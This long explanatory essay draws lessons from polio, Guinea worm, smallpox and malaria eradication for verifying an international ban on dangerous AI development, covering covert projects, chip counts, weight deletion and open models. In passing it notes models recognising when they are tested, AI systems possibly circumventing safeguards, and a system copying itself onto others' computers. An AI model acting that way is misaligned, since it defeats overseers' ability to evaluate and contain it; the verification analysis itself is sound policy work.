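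The programme's own quality checks gave little warning. Many conditions besides polio can suddenly weaken a child's limbs, so the programme expects a working system to report at least two such non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15. Most Nigerian districts reported at least ten times that many. But a district could meet the target with reports from accessible towns even if nobody checked the villages beyond them. Nnadi and colleagues add that reporting was inconsistent even in some areas that workers could visit freely.

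Certifiers now use genetic evidence to look for similar gaps in surveillance. An "orphan" virus is one so different from its nearest known relative that it must have spread undetected for a long time, and the size of the difference indicates how long. Nearly a quarter of the vaccine-derived viruses detected in 2025 were orphans, with the largest numbers in Nigeria and Chad.

### What sewage adds

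Infected people shed poliovirus in their stools whether or not they become ill. Testing sewage can therefore reveal an outbreak that has paralysed nobody, as it did in Israel in 2013.

Israel had used only the injected polio vaccine since 2005. This vaccine protects people from paralysis but does much less than the oral vaccine to stop them passing on the virus. In May 2013 a laboratory found wild poliovirus in sewage collected the previous month in Rahat, a Bedouin town in the south. Stored samples then showed that it had been there since February. Yaari, Kaliner and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling the spread of polio in an IPV-vaccinated population*, estimate that the virus had infected 42 per cent of southern Bedouin children under ten, or more than 20,000 children, by the end of 2014 (plausible range 22 to 65 per cent). That many infections would have caused about a hundred cases of paralysis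 among children with no immunity, but there were none because about 93 per cent of the Bedouin population had received at least two doses of injected vaccine before the discovery.

Without the sewage tests, Israel would have had no obvious reason to act. It gave the oral vaccine to children under ten, and 90 per cent of the targeted Bedouin children received a first dose. According to *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign*, officials expanded sewage sampling to sites serving up to 80 per cent of the population and collected samples weekly instead of monthly. The last positive sample dates from April 2014, and WHO certified the country as polio-free again in April 2015.

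How well sewage testing detects poliovirus depends on how much of the population it covers. *Emergence of genetically linked vaccine-originated poliovirus type 2* reports that Israel's routine network serves about half the population. In Nigeria, the sampled sites covered an average of about 3 per cent of each district's population between 2014 and 2016. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* that, in districts where sampling covered more than a tenth of the population, it had about a 96 per cent chance per month of detecting the virus at the low level they were looking for. Averaged over all districts, including the many with no sampling, the chance was 2.6 per cent.

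Sewage tests can also detect a virus where no cases are reported. Karachi had no cases of wild polio in the first ten months of 2025, but its sewage kept testing positive for related viruses, so the certifiers concluded that the virus was still spreading there. In October 2025, a border closure stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to its reference laboratory in Pakistan, and untested samples piled up. Monitors should not treat missing results as evidence that polio is absent.

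### A formula for clean years

Suppose that monitors start with a probability *p* that a threat is present. If it is, they have a chance *s* of detecting it in each period. After *n* periods in which they find nothing, the probability that it is still present is

*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the probability that the threat was present throughout and the monitors missed it every time. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that there was no threat to find.

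Nightingale and colleagues applied a more detailed version to Nigeria. They first worked out the chance of detecting an infection through paralysis, which requires that the person become paralysed, a health worker report it, someone collect good stool samples, and the laboratory find the virus. They also worked out the chance of detecting the virus in sewage. Together the two methods had only a 5 to 9 per cent chance per month of detecting the virus at the chosen level between 2014 and 2016. If *s* is 7 per cent and the virus had a 50 per cent chance of being present at the start, the simple formula gives a 16 per cent chance that it was still present after 23 months without a detection. Their full model gives 15 per cent.

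The virus had in fact survived. This does not refute the model, since events with a 15 per cent probability happen fairly often, and 85 per cent confidence falls short of the usual 95 per cent standard. The model gives 98 per cent confidence for August 2020, when officials certified that Nigeria had eliminated wild polio. However, the test covered only one country, whose history the modellers already knew, and the results depended heavily on some of their assumptions. They looked for infection at a level of one in 100,000 children. When they tried one in 10,000, the same months without detections gave high confidence by mid-2015 that the virus had gone.

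Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a hidden AI project. The table gives the probability that a project still exists after a number of consecutive years in which monitors find no sign of one.

| Yearly chance of detection | After 5 clean years | After 10 clean years | Clean years needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 37% | 58 |
| 10% | 37% | 26% | 28 |
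| 30% | 14% | 3% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

When detection is weak, people's judgement of whether a threat is gone depends mostly on what they believed at the start. If monitors have a 5 per cent chance each year of detecting a threat that exists, ten clean years would lower a person's estimate that it is still there from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, or from 90 per cent to 84 per cent. Officials with different levels of trust in a rival could therefore see the same decade of clean inspections and still disagree about whether the rival is cheating.

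The formula also assumes that each year is an independent chance to find the threat, which is wrong if the monitors have the same blind spot every year. Suppose that a project, if it exists, has a 20 per cent chance of being somewhere they never look, and that they have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding it anywhere else. Five clean years then leave a 25 per cent chance that it exists, instead of 14 per cent, and further clean years never bring the probability below 17 per cent. Borno was a blind spot of this kind. A second method adds little if it fails in the same places as the first. Nightingale and colleagues treat paralysis reports and sewage tests as independent, but acknowledge that insecurity could disrupt both and make surveillance look better than it is.

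A threat can also return after it has gone. Nightingale and colleagues allow for a chance of about one in 1,000 each month that someone brings polio back into Nigeria. If each period has a chance *r* of a new arrival and a chance *s* that monitoring detects a threat that is present, continued clean results can reduce the probability that the threat is present only to about *r*(1 − *s*) / [*s*(1 − *r*)]. If a new hidden AI project had a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, clean results could reduce the probability that one exists to 5 per cent with *s* at 30 per cent, but only to 39 per cent with *s* at 5 per cent, however long monitoring continued.

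### Flies that return, or never left

When a threat reappears, monitors need to know whether it survived or came back from elsewhere. *Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio* describes how case reports can mislead them. The virus can keep spreading through a long gap in reported cases, or it can die out and return after only a short one.

Californians have argued for more than thirty years about whether the Mediterranean fruit fly is gone from the state. Trappers have caught the fly repeatedly, often around Los Angeles, despite a series of eradication programmes that officials declared successful. In 1991 the entomologist James Carey argued that the fly had never left. Catches kept recurring in the same areas, as they would if a resident population were usually too small for the traps to detect. *From trickle to flood*, which Carey later co-wrote, extends the argument to other fruit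 fly species.

State and federal officials replied that travellers and parcels keep bringing infested fruit into California, so each outbreak is new. They also argued that a resident population should soon grow large enough to infest orchards, because the fly breeds fast and the climate suits it. Whether the fly is established affects trade, because other countries restrict fruit from places where it is.

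Empty traps between outbreaks don't show which explanation is right, since both predict them. Genetic comparisons help more, as they did in Borno. They have indicated that at least some outbreaks came from separate introductions, so a single resident population probably doesn't explain every catch. But the fly could still have survived between some outbreaks. Monitors can also release a known number of marked flies and count how many the traps recover. This measures *s* directly, although marked flies released near traps may be easier to catch than a few wild ones scattered across a city.

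### What would give away a hidden AI project?

Inspectors could detect a very large covert training run more easily than covert research into better methods, because the run needs a conspicuous data centre and the research often takes far less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's finding that developers came up with around half of the innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

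Small experiments of this kind resemble silent polio infections, and a large training run resembles a case of paralysis. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to build a more capable system would probably have to do something more visible eventually. However, vaccinators can still stop an outbreak after a case of paralysis reveals it, whereas a large training run might itself produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

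Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying limits on AI research, or to make violations less likely.

| Aimed at | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, record-keeping |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code, monitoring what models are used for |
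| Spread of systems and knowledge | 3 | Securing weights, protecting algorithms and data |

Seventeen of the 28 operate mainly at organisations or on chips that inspectors already know about. On their own, they would be like Nigeria's paralysis reports from accessible towns, which were useful but gave no information about places nobody was checking. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding covert projects.

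Whistleblowing and intelligence gathering are both available now, and governments have experience of using them. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies have long searched for secret weapons programmes, but Scher expects AI research to be harder to find because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace. Some other methods have been weaker in practice than they look in law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

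The chance that someone will report a covert project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each insider has a one in 1,000 chance of coming forward in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 insiders would have a 39 per cent yearly chance of exposure, and one with 20 insiders only 2 per cent. AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, and Scher notes that if they become capable enough, a covert project would still need computing power but no longer many human experts. Whistleblowing might therefore become less effective over the course of a treaty, even if people remained just as willing to speak up.

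A sudden improvement in a country's AI systems could also be a sign of secret research. Scher suggests having outsiders test models for gains that the permitted computing and methods cannot explain. Like polio surveillance that waits for cases of paralysis, this can miss hidden activity, because evaluators can test only the models they can access. Current tests would at best justify further investigation, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a given amount of computing should produce, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

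### Counting chips instead of finding buildings

Sewage testing works because every infected person leaves a trace, even those who never become ill. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, which every project needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips as the main approach and searching for secret data centres as a supplement. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training increasingly let developers use many smaller sites effectively as one. Chips, however, come through a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch.

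If governments agreed, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips whose location inspectors could verify from timed signals exchanged with servers around the world. These chips would require fewer visits but better protection against tampering. A covert project would then show up as a shortfall in the count. The shortfall might appear before any training began, which would give inspectors more time than if the first sign were a suspicious data centre.

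A shortfall in a chip count shows that chips are missing but not how they are being used, and the count has to start from an accurate total. Monitors would not have that total today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, while documented evidence points to fewer than half that number.

Plan A's forecasters think that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, Astral Codex Ten reports. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments acted competently, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is a judgement, and the forecasters had differing intuitions about it.

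Even a small percentage could be a lot of computing power. One branch of the scenario gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let a country leave 16 H100s undeclared, and these would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. If 500,000 could work together just as efficiently, they would reach it in about half an hour.

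Plan A can tolerate a hidden project better than the draft treaty can, because it allows supervised developers with far more computing power to stay ahead of one, and the treaty does not. It expects a project with a fraction of a per cent of the world's computing power to progress slowly. It also limits improvements in algorithms, which could leak to a covert project more easily than chips could. Plan A says monitors would very likely detect a project of that size eventually, and expects better lie detectors and other verification technology to allow high confidence by 2040.

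### False alarms

Nightingale and colleagues assume that polio surveillance produces no false positives, since laboratories follow up and confirm every detection. Signs of a covert AI project would seldom be so clear. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a proposal under which the United States and China would sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. In one of its examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead.

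Even a modest rate of false alarms can make most alarms wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of suspected countries have a covert project. If, in a given year, monitors detect 30 per cent of these projects and wrongly raise the alarm about 5 per cent of innocent countries, only 40 per cent of alarms will be correct. Monitors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would miss more real projects. This would lower *s*, so a year without an alarm would be weaker evidence that no project exists. The trade-off is especially difficult when an alarm might lead to a military strike.

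AI Frontiers also argues that chips and data centres can be a misleading guide to a country's progress. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. DeepSeek was a known company, not a secret project. The officials had misjudged what it could do, and counting chips would not have corrected that mistake.

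Nobody has measured *s* for a covert AI project, and estimates such as those for Plan A are no substitute for a test. A treaty body could arrange a test similar to fruit fly researchers' releases of marked flies. With the body's consent, a government would set up a harmless decoy project without telling the inspectors and see how long they took to notice it. Inspectors could also learn from real discoveries. If they found a project that had been running for six years, they would know that six years of clean reports had been wrong, and could check whether the same methods were still producing clean reports elsewhere.

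## Where do threats survive when a campaign seems to have won?

Monitors can miss a threat for years if it survives somewhere they have no reason to search. This happened in the campaign against yellow fever that began in 1915. Its organisers believed that the virus passed only between people and *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that breeds in water tanks and jars around houses. If they were right, clearing the mosquito from large cities would also end the disease in smaller towns, which were repeatedly reinfected from the cities. By the mid-1920s cases had become rare in the Americas. But in 1932 investigators in a rural valley in Brazil found an outbreak of yellow fever and no *Aedes aegypti*. The virus was living in forest monkeys. Mosquitoes in the treetops spread it among the monkeys, and people caught it when they entered the forest to cut wood or clear land.

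The yellow fever vaccine, developed in the 1930s, protects people well, but the virus keeps coming back because it survives in the monkeys of the Amazon, which nobody can vaccinate. Between 2016 and 2018 it spread through forests near Brazil's largest cities and caused more than 2,000 confirmed human cases.

A campaign can succeed even when a disease also infects wild animals. Mass vaccination had eliminated dog rabies from most of Europe by the mid-twentieth century, and a variant in foxes became apparent only afterwards. Vaccination teams later eliminated rabies from western Europe's foxes too, by scattering baits that contained an oral vaccine. Klepac and colleagues see this as challenging the idea that an infection cannot be eliminated from wildlife. Rinderpest infected wild buffalo, but it died out in them once enough cattle were immune. The outcome depends on whether the wild animals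 can sustain the infection by themselves and whether the campaign has a way to reach them.

### Guinea worm in dogs

For about 25 years the Guinea worm campaign assumed that the parasite depended on people. Villagers occasionally reported worms in dogs, but specialists took these for another species or for stray infections from humans. Past experience seemed to support them. Nobody in the Uzbek city of Bukhara had the worm after 1931, and it disappeared from the city's dogs a few years later (Durrant, Thiele and colleagues, 2020, *Population genomic evidence that human and animal infections in Africa come from…*).

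The campaign's early success also discouraged research. Human cases fell by 99.9 per cent between 1986 and 2010, which seemed to confirm what everyone believed about the parasite. Organisers therefore saw little need to study its biology or develop tests for early infection, according to WHO's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026).

Chad reported no cases of Guinea worm disease in 2000 and stopped actively searching for it, according to *Investigation of Dracunculiasis Transmission among Humans, Chad, 2013–2017*. It then relied on clinics and villages to report the disease, and no human cases were reported until 2010. In April 2012 the programme began active searches in nearly 700 villages, and searchers found worms emerging from dogs. *Population genetic analysis of Chadian Guinea worms* attributes the apparent comeback to inadequate national surveillance,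 citing four assessments by WHO certification teams.

Genetic evidence indicates that Guinea worm had been in Chad all along. If it had died out and a few travellers had brought it back, the new population would have descended from a few worms and would vary little. Durrant and colleagues sequenced worms from dogs, people and other animals, and found much more variation than that. They also found that dogs and people carry the same population of worms, so an infected dog can contaminate a pond that a person later drinks from. The genomes do not show whether dogs or unreported human cases carried the parasite through the decade without reported cases.

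The campaign's water filters probably could not stop dogs from catching the worm, because fish and frogs can carry the larvae, and dogs eat raw fish and the guts that people throw away. In February 2015 Chad began paying the equivalent of $20 to anyone who reported and tied up an infected dog, according to *Progress Toward Global Eradication of Dracunculiasis*. The table shows worldwide counts from that year.

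| Year | Human cases | Infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22 | about 500 |
| 2016 | 25 | about 1,050 |
| 2017 | 30 | about 860 |
| 2018 | 28 | 1,102 |
| 2019 | 54 | about 1,950 |
| 2020 | 27 | about 1,600 |
| 2021 | 15 | 863 |
| 2022 | 13 | about 690 |
| 2023 | 14 | 854 |
| 2024 | 15 | 664 |
| 2025 | 10 | 684 |
| 2026, to August | at least 5 | over 500 |

Programmes sometimes revise the animal figures. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues reported 886 infections for 2023 in *Progress Toward Global Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease) Eradication, January 2023–June 2024*, but 854 in their next report, *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. Some of the early rise came from better searching and the new reward, so the worm was not necessarily spreading faster. A reader who saw only the human column would think the campaign had been nearly finished since 2015.

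Chad cut Guinea worm infections in dogs by 94 per cent, from 1,935 in 2019 to 117 in 2025. Villagers tie up dogs during the season when the worm spreads most, bury fish waste, and report infections for a reward. Health workers treat ponds with temephos, a chemical that kills the water fleas in which the larvae develop. The treatment leaves little margin for error because larvae need about 14 days inside a flea to become infectious. A survey of 21 water bodies in Chad in July 2025 found that temephos reduced water fleas by about 65 per cent for about the same length of time.

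While Chad was reducing its infections, the worm established itself again in Cameroon, which borders Chad. WHO had certified Cameroon as free of Guinea worm in 2007, but infected dogs from Chad brought it back in 2019. By 2025 Cameroon had 445 infected animals, nearly two-thirds of the world's infections, all in 19 villages of one district. These figures come from *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026), published by The Carter Center, the American charity that leads the campaign. WHO reclassified Cameroon as endemic in April 2026. Heavier effort there seems to be working. *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports 88 animal infections in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025.

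Infections in wild animals are harder to find and treat. In 2025, South Sudan found worms that had not yet emerged in 13 wild carnivores, including wildcats, servals and a hyena. Staff now trap small carnivores and fit them with GPS collars to learn which ponds need treatment. In Ethiopia, the worm also infects baboons. A 29-year-old man there developed the disease in January 2026, probably after drinking from forest ponds that baboons used. Investigators interviewed 13,056 people and checked 881 dogs and 282 cats around his village but found no other infections.

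Even the counts of infected animals are too low. Researchers in Chad tested the blood of 800 dogs over six months for antibodies to Guinea worm. They found antibodies in every group, including adult dogs and puppies that seemed uninfected, except dogs from a district without the disease. Some results may be false positives from related parasites, but genetic studies indicate that infections are going undetected in every affected country. In November 2026, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* reported that animal infections were rising again in one southern province of Chad after several years of decline.

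The discovery also changed the campaign's goal. Since 2023, WHO's definition of eradication has required three years without an emerging worm in any human or animal worldwide. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) says this target "still feels some distance away".

### People who carry polio for years

Polio can survive in a small number of patients. Some people born with immune deficiencies cannot clear the weakened virus in the oral vaccine and go on shedding it for years. One British man shed it for about 28 years. The virus can become dangerous again, so one patient could restart polio in a country that had stopped vaccinating.

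People with immune deficiencies who carry poliovirus may already have spread it on a small scale. The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication describes an outbreak of type 1 vaccine-derived virus in Algeria as a potential spillover from such a patient. Pakistan now has 81 sites that test people with immune deficiencies for poliovirus. Doctors can offer those who test positive only one antiviral drug, and only for compassionate use. A campaign can tie up dogs or poison ponds, but it can't use such measures on patients, and the commission wants health workers to respect ethical limits when they follow these patients up.

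### What laboratories kept

Scientists also preserve pathogens deliberately. Dozens of laboratories held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. WHO persuaded most of them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s only two official collections remained. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

In August 1978, less than ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with the disease. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham and worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died the following month. Investigators matched the virus to a strain that the laboratory had been handling, but they never settled how it had reached her. Her death led other laboratories to give up their stocks of the virus sooner.

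However, an official list includes only the stocks that people remember. In July 2014 staff clearing a cold-storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials labelled as smallpox. They apparently dated from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus. For decades the United States had told other countries, mistakenly but in good faith, that all its smallpox was in Atlanta. Government scientists destroyed the vials in 2015 while WHO representatives watched.

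WHO's member states agreed in 1996 that the two official collections of smallpox virus should be destroyed by 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed the deadline. Supporters of destruction, who included Henderson, argue that the greatest remaining danger is an accident or theft at one of the laboratories, and that scientists can do most useful research without live virus. Opponents want to keep the virus to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits in case smallpox returns from a forgotten vial or a secret weapons programme. Destroying the collections would eliminate the risk of an accident at either site but would not prove the virus was gone everywhere.

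Polio poses the same problem on a larger scale, because many more laboratories have worked with the virus and manufacturers use live virus to make the injected vaccine. Countries must concentrate their poliovirus in a few named facilities, appoint a national authority to oversee them, and have them audited against a common standard. The number of facilities fell from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries in October 2025. South Africa had the only facility in WHO's African region and gave it up by destroying the infectious material.

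Certifying the remaining facilities has been much slower, even though their addresses are known and the countries they are in support the eradication of polio. By November 2025 only three, in Belgium, Denmark and South Korea, had full certificates, although all were supposed to have them by the end of 2026. The certifiers had no information about containment in the United States, which has 22 designated facilities. None of China's seven facilities had even the preliminary certificate.

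### Rebuilding a virus from its sequence

Even after every sample of a virus is destroyed, someone may be able to recreate it from its published genetic sequence. In 2002 researchers in New York made infectious poliovirus this way, from a sequence about 7,500 letters long. The smallpox genome is far longer, and for some years that seemed to make the virus too difficult to recreate.

A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans then rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed had disappeared from nature, using its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered from a commercial company. The work, published in 2018, took about six months and cost around $100,000. The smallpox sequence has also been public since the 1990s.

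So people can use published knowledge to recreate something that was destroyed, but the team needed more than the sequence. They had long experience with poxviruses, a suitable laboratory, a living relative of the virus, and a company willing to make the DNA. WHO forbids anyone outside the two official laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, and many DNA companies check orders for dangerous sequences. Although these checks don't cover every supplier, governments can obstruct someone who already has the information by controlling the DNA that person still needs.

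The same reasoning applies to AI, with chips in place of DNA. Many methods for training large models are public, and nobody can withdraw them. A developer using them to rebuild a model would still need the computing power to train it, which costs far more than Evans's DNA. Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence, so a ban on building it would begin before the most dangerous knowledge existed. This advantage would end if someone worked out the missing steps.

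### Weights that nobody can prove are gone

A developer who already has a model's weights does not need to repeat the training, because a copy works as well as the original. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. A file of that size fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can send it in a little over two hours.

A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model it had trained could not prove this to a rival, according to Barnett, who calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips, and developers save many intermediate versions as they go. Even a tamper-proof log of all these copies could miss one that someone had extracted by measuring signals leaking from the hardware, such as its power consumption. The developer could do this more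 easily than any outsider because it owns the machines.

Better satellites or more informants might let inspectors find a hidden data centre, but a copy of the model's weights could be on any disk in the world. If 1,000 people had access to the weights and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having kept a copy, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one copy survived. Inspecting the original data centre would not reduce that chance.

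A hidden copy of a model is a greater threat because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go undeclared. A cluster of 16 could run one of today's largest open models immediately, although it would be far too slow to train one.

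To stop people from running a dangerous model, inspectors would have to lower the limit and find clusters of a dozen chips, much smaller than the treaty's drafters are confident of detecting. Inspectors could require chips at known data centres to run only approved models, but this would not stop a copy running elsewhere. A model able to do AI research would be the most dangerous, since its owner could use it to find better training methods without any large training run. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training such a model.

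### Models already released

Developers have already spread many models around the world by publishing their weights. The best of these are close behind the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to calculate a lag of about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag for cybersecurity.

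All these figures compare open models with the best closed models available to the public. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased systems, so open models are further behind the true frontier. Even so, if governments stopped all AI development tomorrow, anyone with suitable hardware could keep using open models about as good as the best ones available to the public a few months ago.

A recall would not remove every copy of a released model. If 100,000 people had downloaded it and 99.9 per cent of them obeyed an order to delete it, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be copied for everyone who wanted the model back. Chad greatly reduced the chance that a person would be exposed to Guinea worm by cutting infections in dogs by 94 per cent, but deleting 94 per cent of the copies of a file would barely inconvenience someone determined to find one.

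Governments can still stop this reservoir from growing by forbidding developers to publish stronger models and limiting further training on old ones. If a developer had shared weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though they could not easily verify that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, their only remaining option is to control the chips, and even that might fail against a system able to copy itself onto other people's computers.

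### Chips outside any register

Chips are the easiest of these stores to reduce, because each one is a physical object that can be in only one place. Inspectors can seize it, lock it in a monitored building or destroy it. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. This makes most of that computing power easy to find, but a small untracked share can still be large in absolute terms.

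Smuggled chips are probably the largest part of that share. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If that is right, and the chips have as much memory relative to their speed as an H100, they could make up about 41,000 clusters, each equivalent to 16 H100s and able to run a one-terabyte model. Some smuggled chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors could find without sales records, but nobody knows how many.

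Authorities can also lose track of chips without anyone breaking the law. Barnett thinks governments might stockpile chips before a ban takes effect, and might refuse to let foreign inspectors count those in military data centres. The number of chips in smaller countries is also growing fast. Future chips could be required to verify their location before they work, and companies could rent computing power to small customers instead of selling them hardware. Neither measure would recover chips that smugglers have already moved.

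A hidden stock of chips that nobody could replenish would gradually wear out. If a tenth failed each year, fewer than half would still work after seven years. But the surviving chips would become more useful if training methods kept improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest of these rates, seven years of progress would make each surviving chip about 2,000 times as productive, so the stock could do about 1,000 times as much as when its owners hid it. Waiting for the hardware to fail would therefore work only if governments also stopped the research.

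Barnett rates how hard it would be to undo developments that would make AI harder to restrain. The ratings are judgements, but they differ clearly between hardware and software.

| Development | How hard to undo |
|---|---|
| Owners find ways to deceive the monitoring of declared chips | Reversible |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult |
| Governments cannot track new chips | Difficult |
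| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Training methods keep improving | Almost impossible |

### Are the released models dangerous enough to matter?

The open models already in circulation may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, so they may not need to be recalled. Barnett's plan depends on this, since it would let people keep running existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Many people have used open models for years without causing a catastrophe. Bukhara offers an encouraging precedent, because the worm survived in dogs there for a while but could not sustain itself in them. Leftover models would likewise do little harm if they could not restart the problem.

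The reply is weaker if a model can be dangerous because of what it helps people build. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop another system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. An open model might qualify because it was good at AI research, even if it could do little damage itself. Nobody can yet measure this reliably. A model that seemed harmless at release may also become dangerous later, because people can get more out of the same weights by letting the model work longer on each problem.

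Even if the reply is right about the models of December 2026, it may soon be wrong. If the three-month lag holds, open models will match today's best public systems by about March 2027. A government trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation would have to halt releases before the first dangerous model appeared. Barnett warns that the government might discover the threshold for danger only after someone had crossed it.

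## Can a threat adapt to the measures used against it?

A threat can survive a campaign by changing until the campaign's measures no longer work on it. The malaria programme of 1955–1969 depended on the insecticide DDT and a few drugs, but mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites to the drugs. A restraint regime for AI would also depend on a few main measures, above all the compute threshold. Better training methods could make that threshold less effective even if nobody set out to evade it, and AI systems might learn to get around other safeguards.

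### The odds of a single escape

Suppose that a measure acts on *N* copies of a threat, and that each copy has a small chance *u* of carrying a change that lets it escape. The chance that none escapes is (1 − *u*)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−*Nu*) when *u* is small. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−*Nu*)

The product *Nu* is the average number of escapes to expect. If it is 1, the chance of at least one escape is 63 per cent. If it is 0.1, the chance is about 10 per cent, and if it is 10, an escape is almost certain. A campaign can lower the risk by reducing the chance of escape per copy or the number of copies, and a tenfold cut in either has the same effect.

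A second measure helps far more than that if it works in a different way from the first. Suppose a patient carries ten billion bacteria and one in 100 million can survive a particular drug, so about 100 will survive treatment. If the doctor gives a second, unrelated drug at the same time, with the same odds, only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ can survive both, and the chance that this patient carries one is about one in a million.

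Giving the drugs one after the other loses most of this benefit. The 100 survivors of the first drug can multiply back to ten billion, all resistant to it, before the doctor tries the second. The benefit also disappears if one change defeats both drugs. If one bacterium in a billion has such a change, about ten will survive both, and adding more drugs that the same change defeats will not help.

### Malaria parasites and mosquitoes

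The malaria programme sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. This exposed huge numbers of mosquitoes to the same poison for years. Entomologists had found resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece by 1951. The programme's planners knew about resistance and treated it as a reason to hurry, hoping to stop transmission before resistance spread. Where the work took longer than planned, they had few good substitutes for DDT.

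Most mosquito nets have since relied on pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* records resistance to pyrethroids in 48 of the 53 countries that monitored it between 2020 and 2024.

Malaria drugs have also failed as parasites evolved resistance, first chloroquine and then its successor, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. Doctors now treat most malaria with a combination of a fast-acting drug derived from artemisinin, which kills most of the parasites, and a longer-lasting partner drug, which kills the rest. In places with partial resistance to artemisinin, the first drug works more slowly and leaves many more parasites for the partner drug to kill. Patients usually still recover, but the larger *N* makes resistance to the partner drug more likely too.

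Partial resistance to artemisinin appeared first in Southeast Asia and is now spreading in Africa. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) lists four African countries with confirmed resistance (Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania). Researchers suspect it in another four. In some places with heavy transmission, including in Uganda, more than half of the parasites carry mutations linked to resistance. allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (2026) reports that a nationwide genetic survey also found such mutations in Ethiopia. GMJ News' *Artemisinin Resistance Surges in East Africa, Threatening Malaria Treatment Efficacy* (2026) describes an Imperial College London study that mapped the spread of resistance across the region. WHO also sees possible signs that the drugs used with artemisinin are becoming less effective.

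Some malaria parasites have evolved to escape diagnostic tests. Many rapid tests look for a protein called HRP2, and parasites that have lost the gene for it can go undetected. Scientists have reported such parasites in 42 countries where malaria is endemic. Treating only people who test positive can favour these parasites, because it removes the detectable ones and leaves the others to spread.

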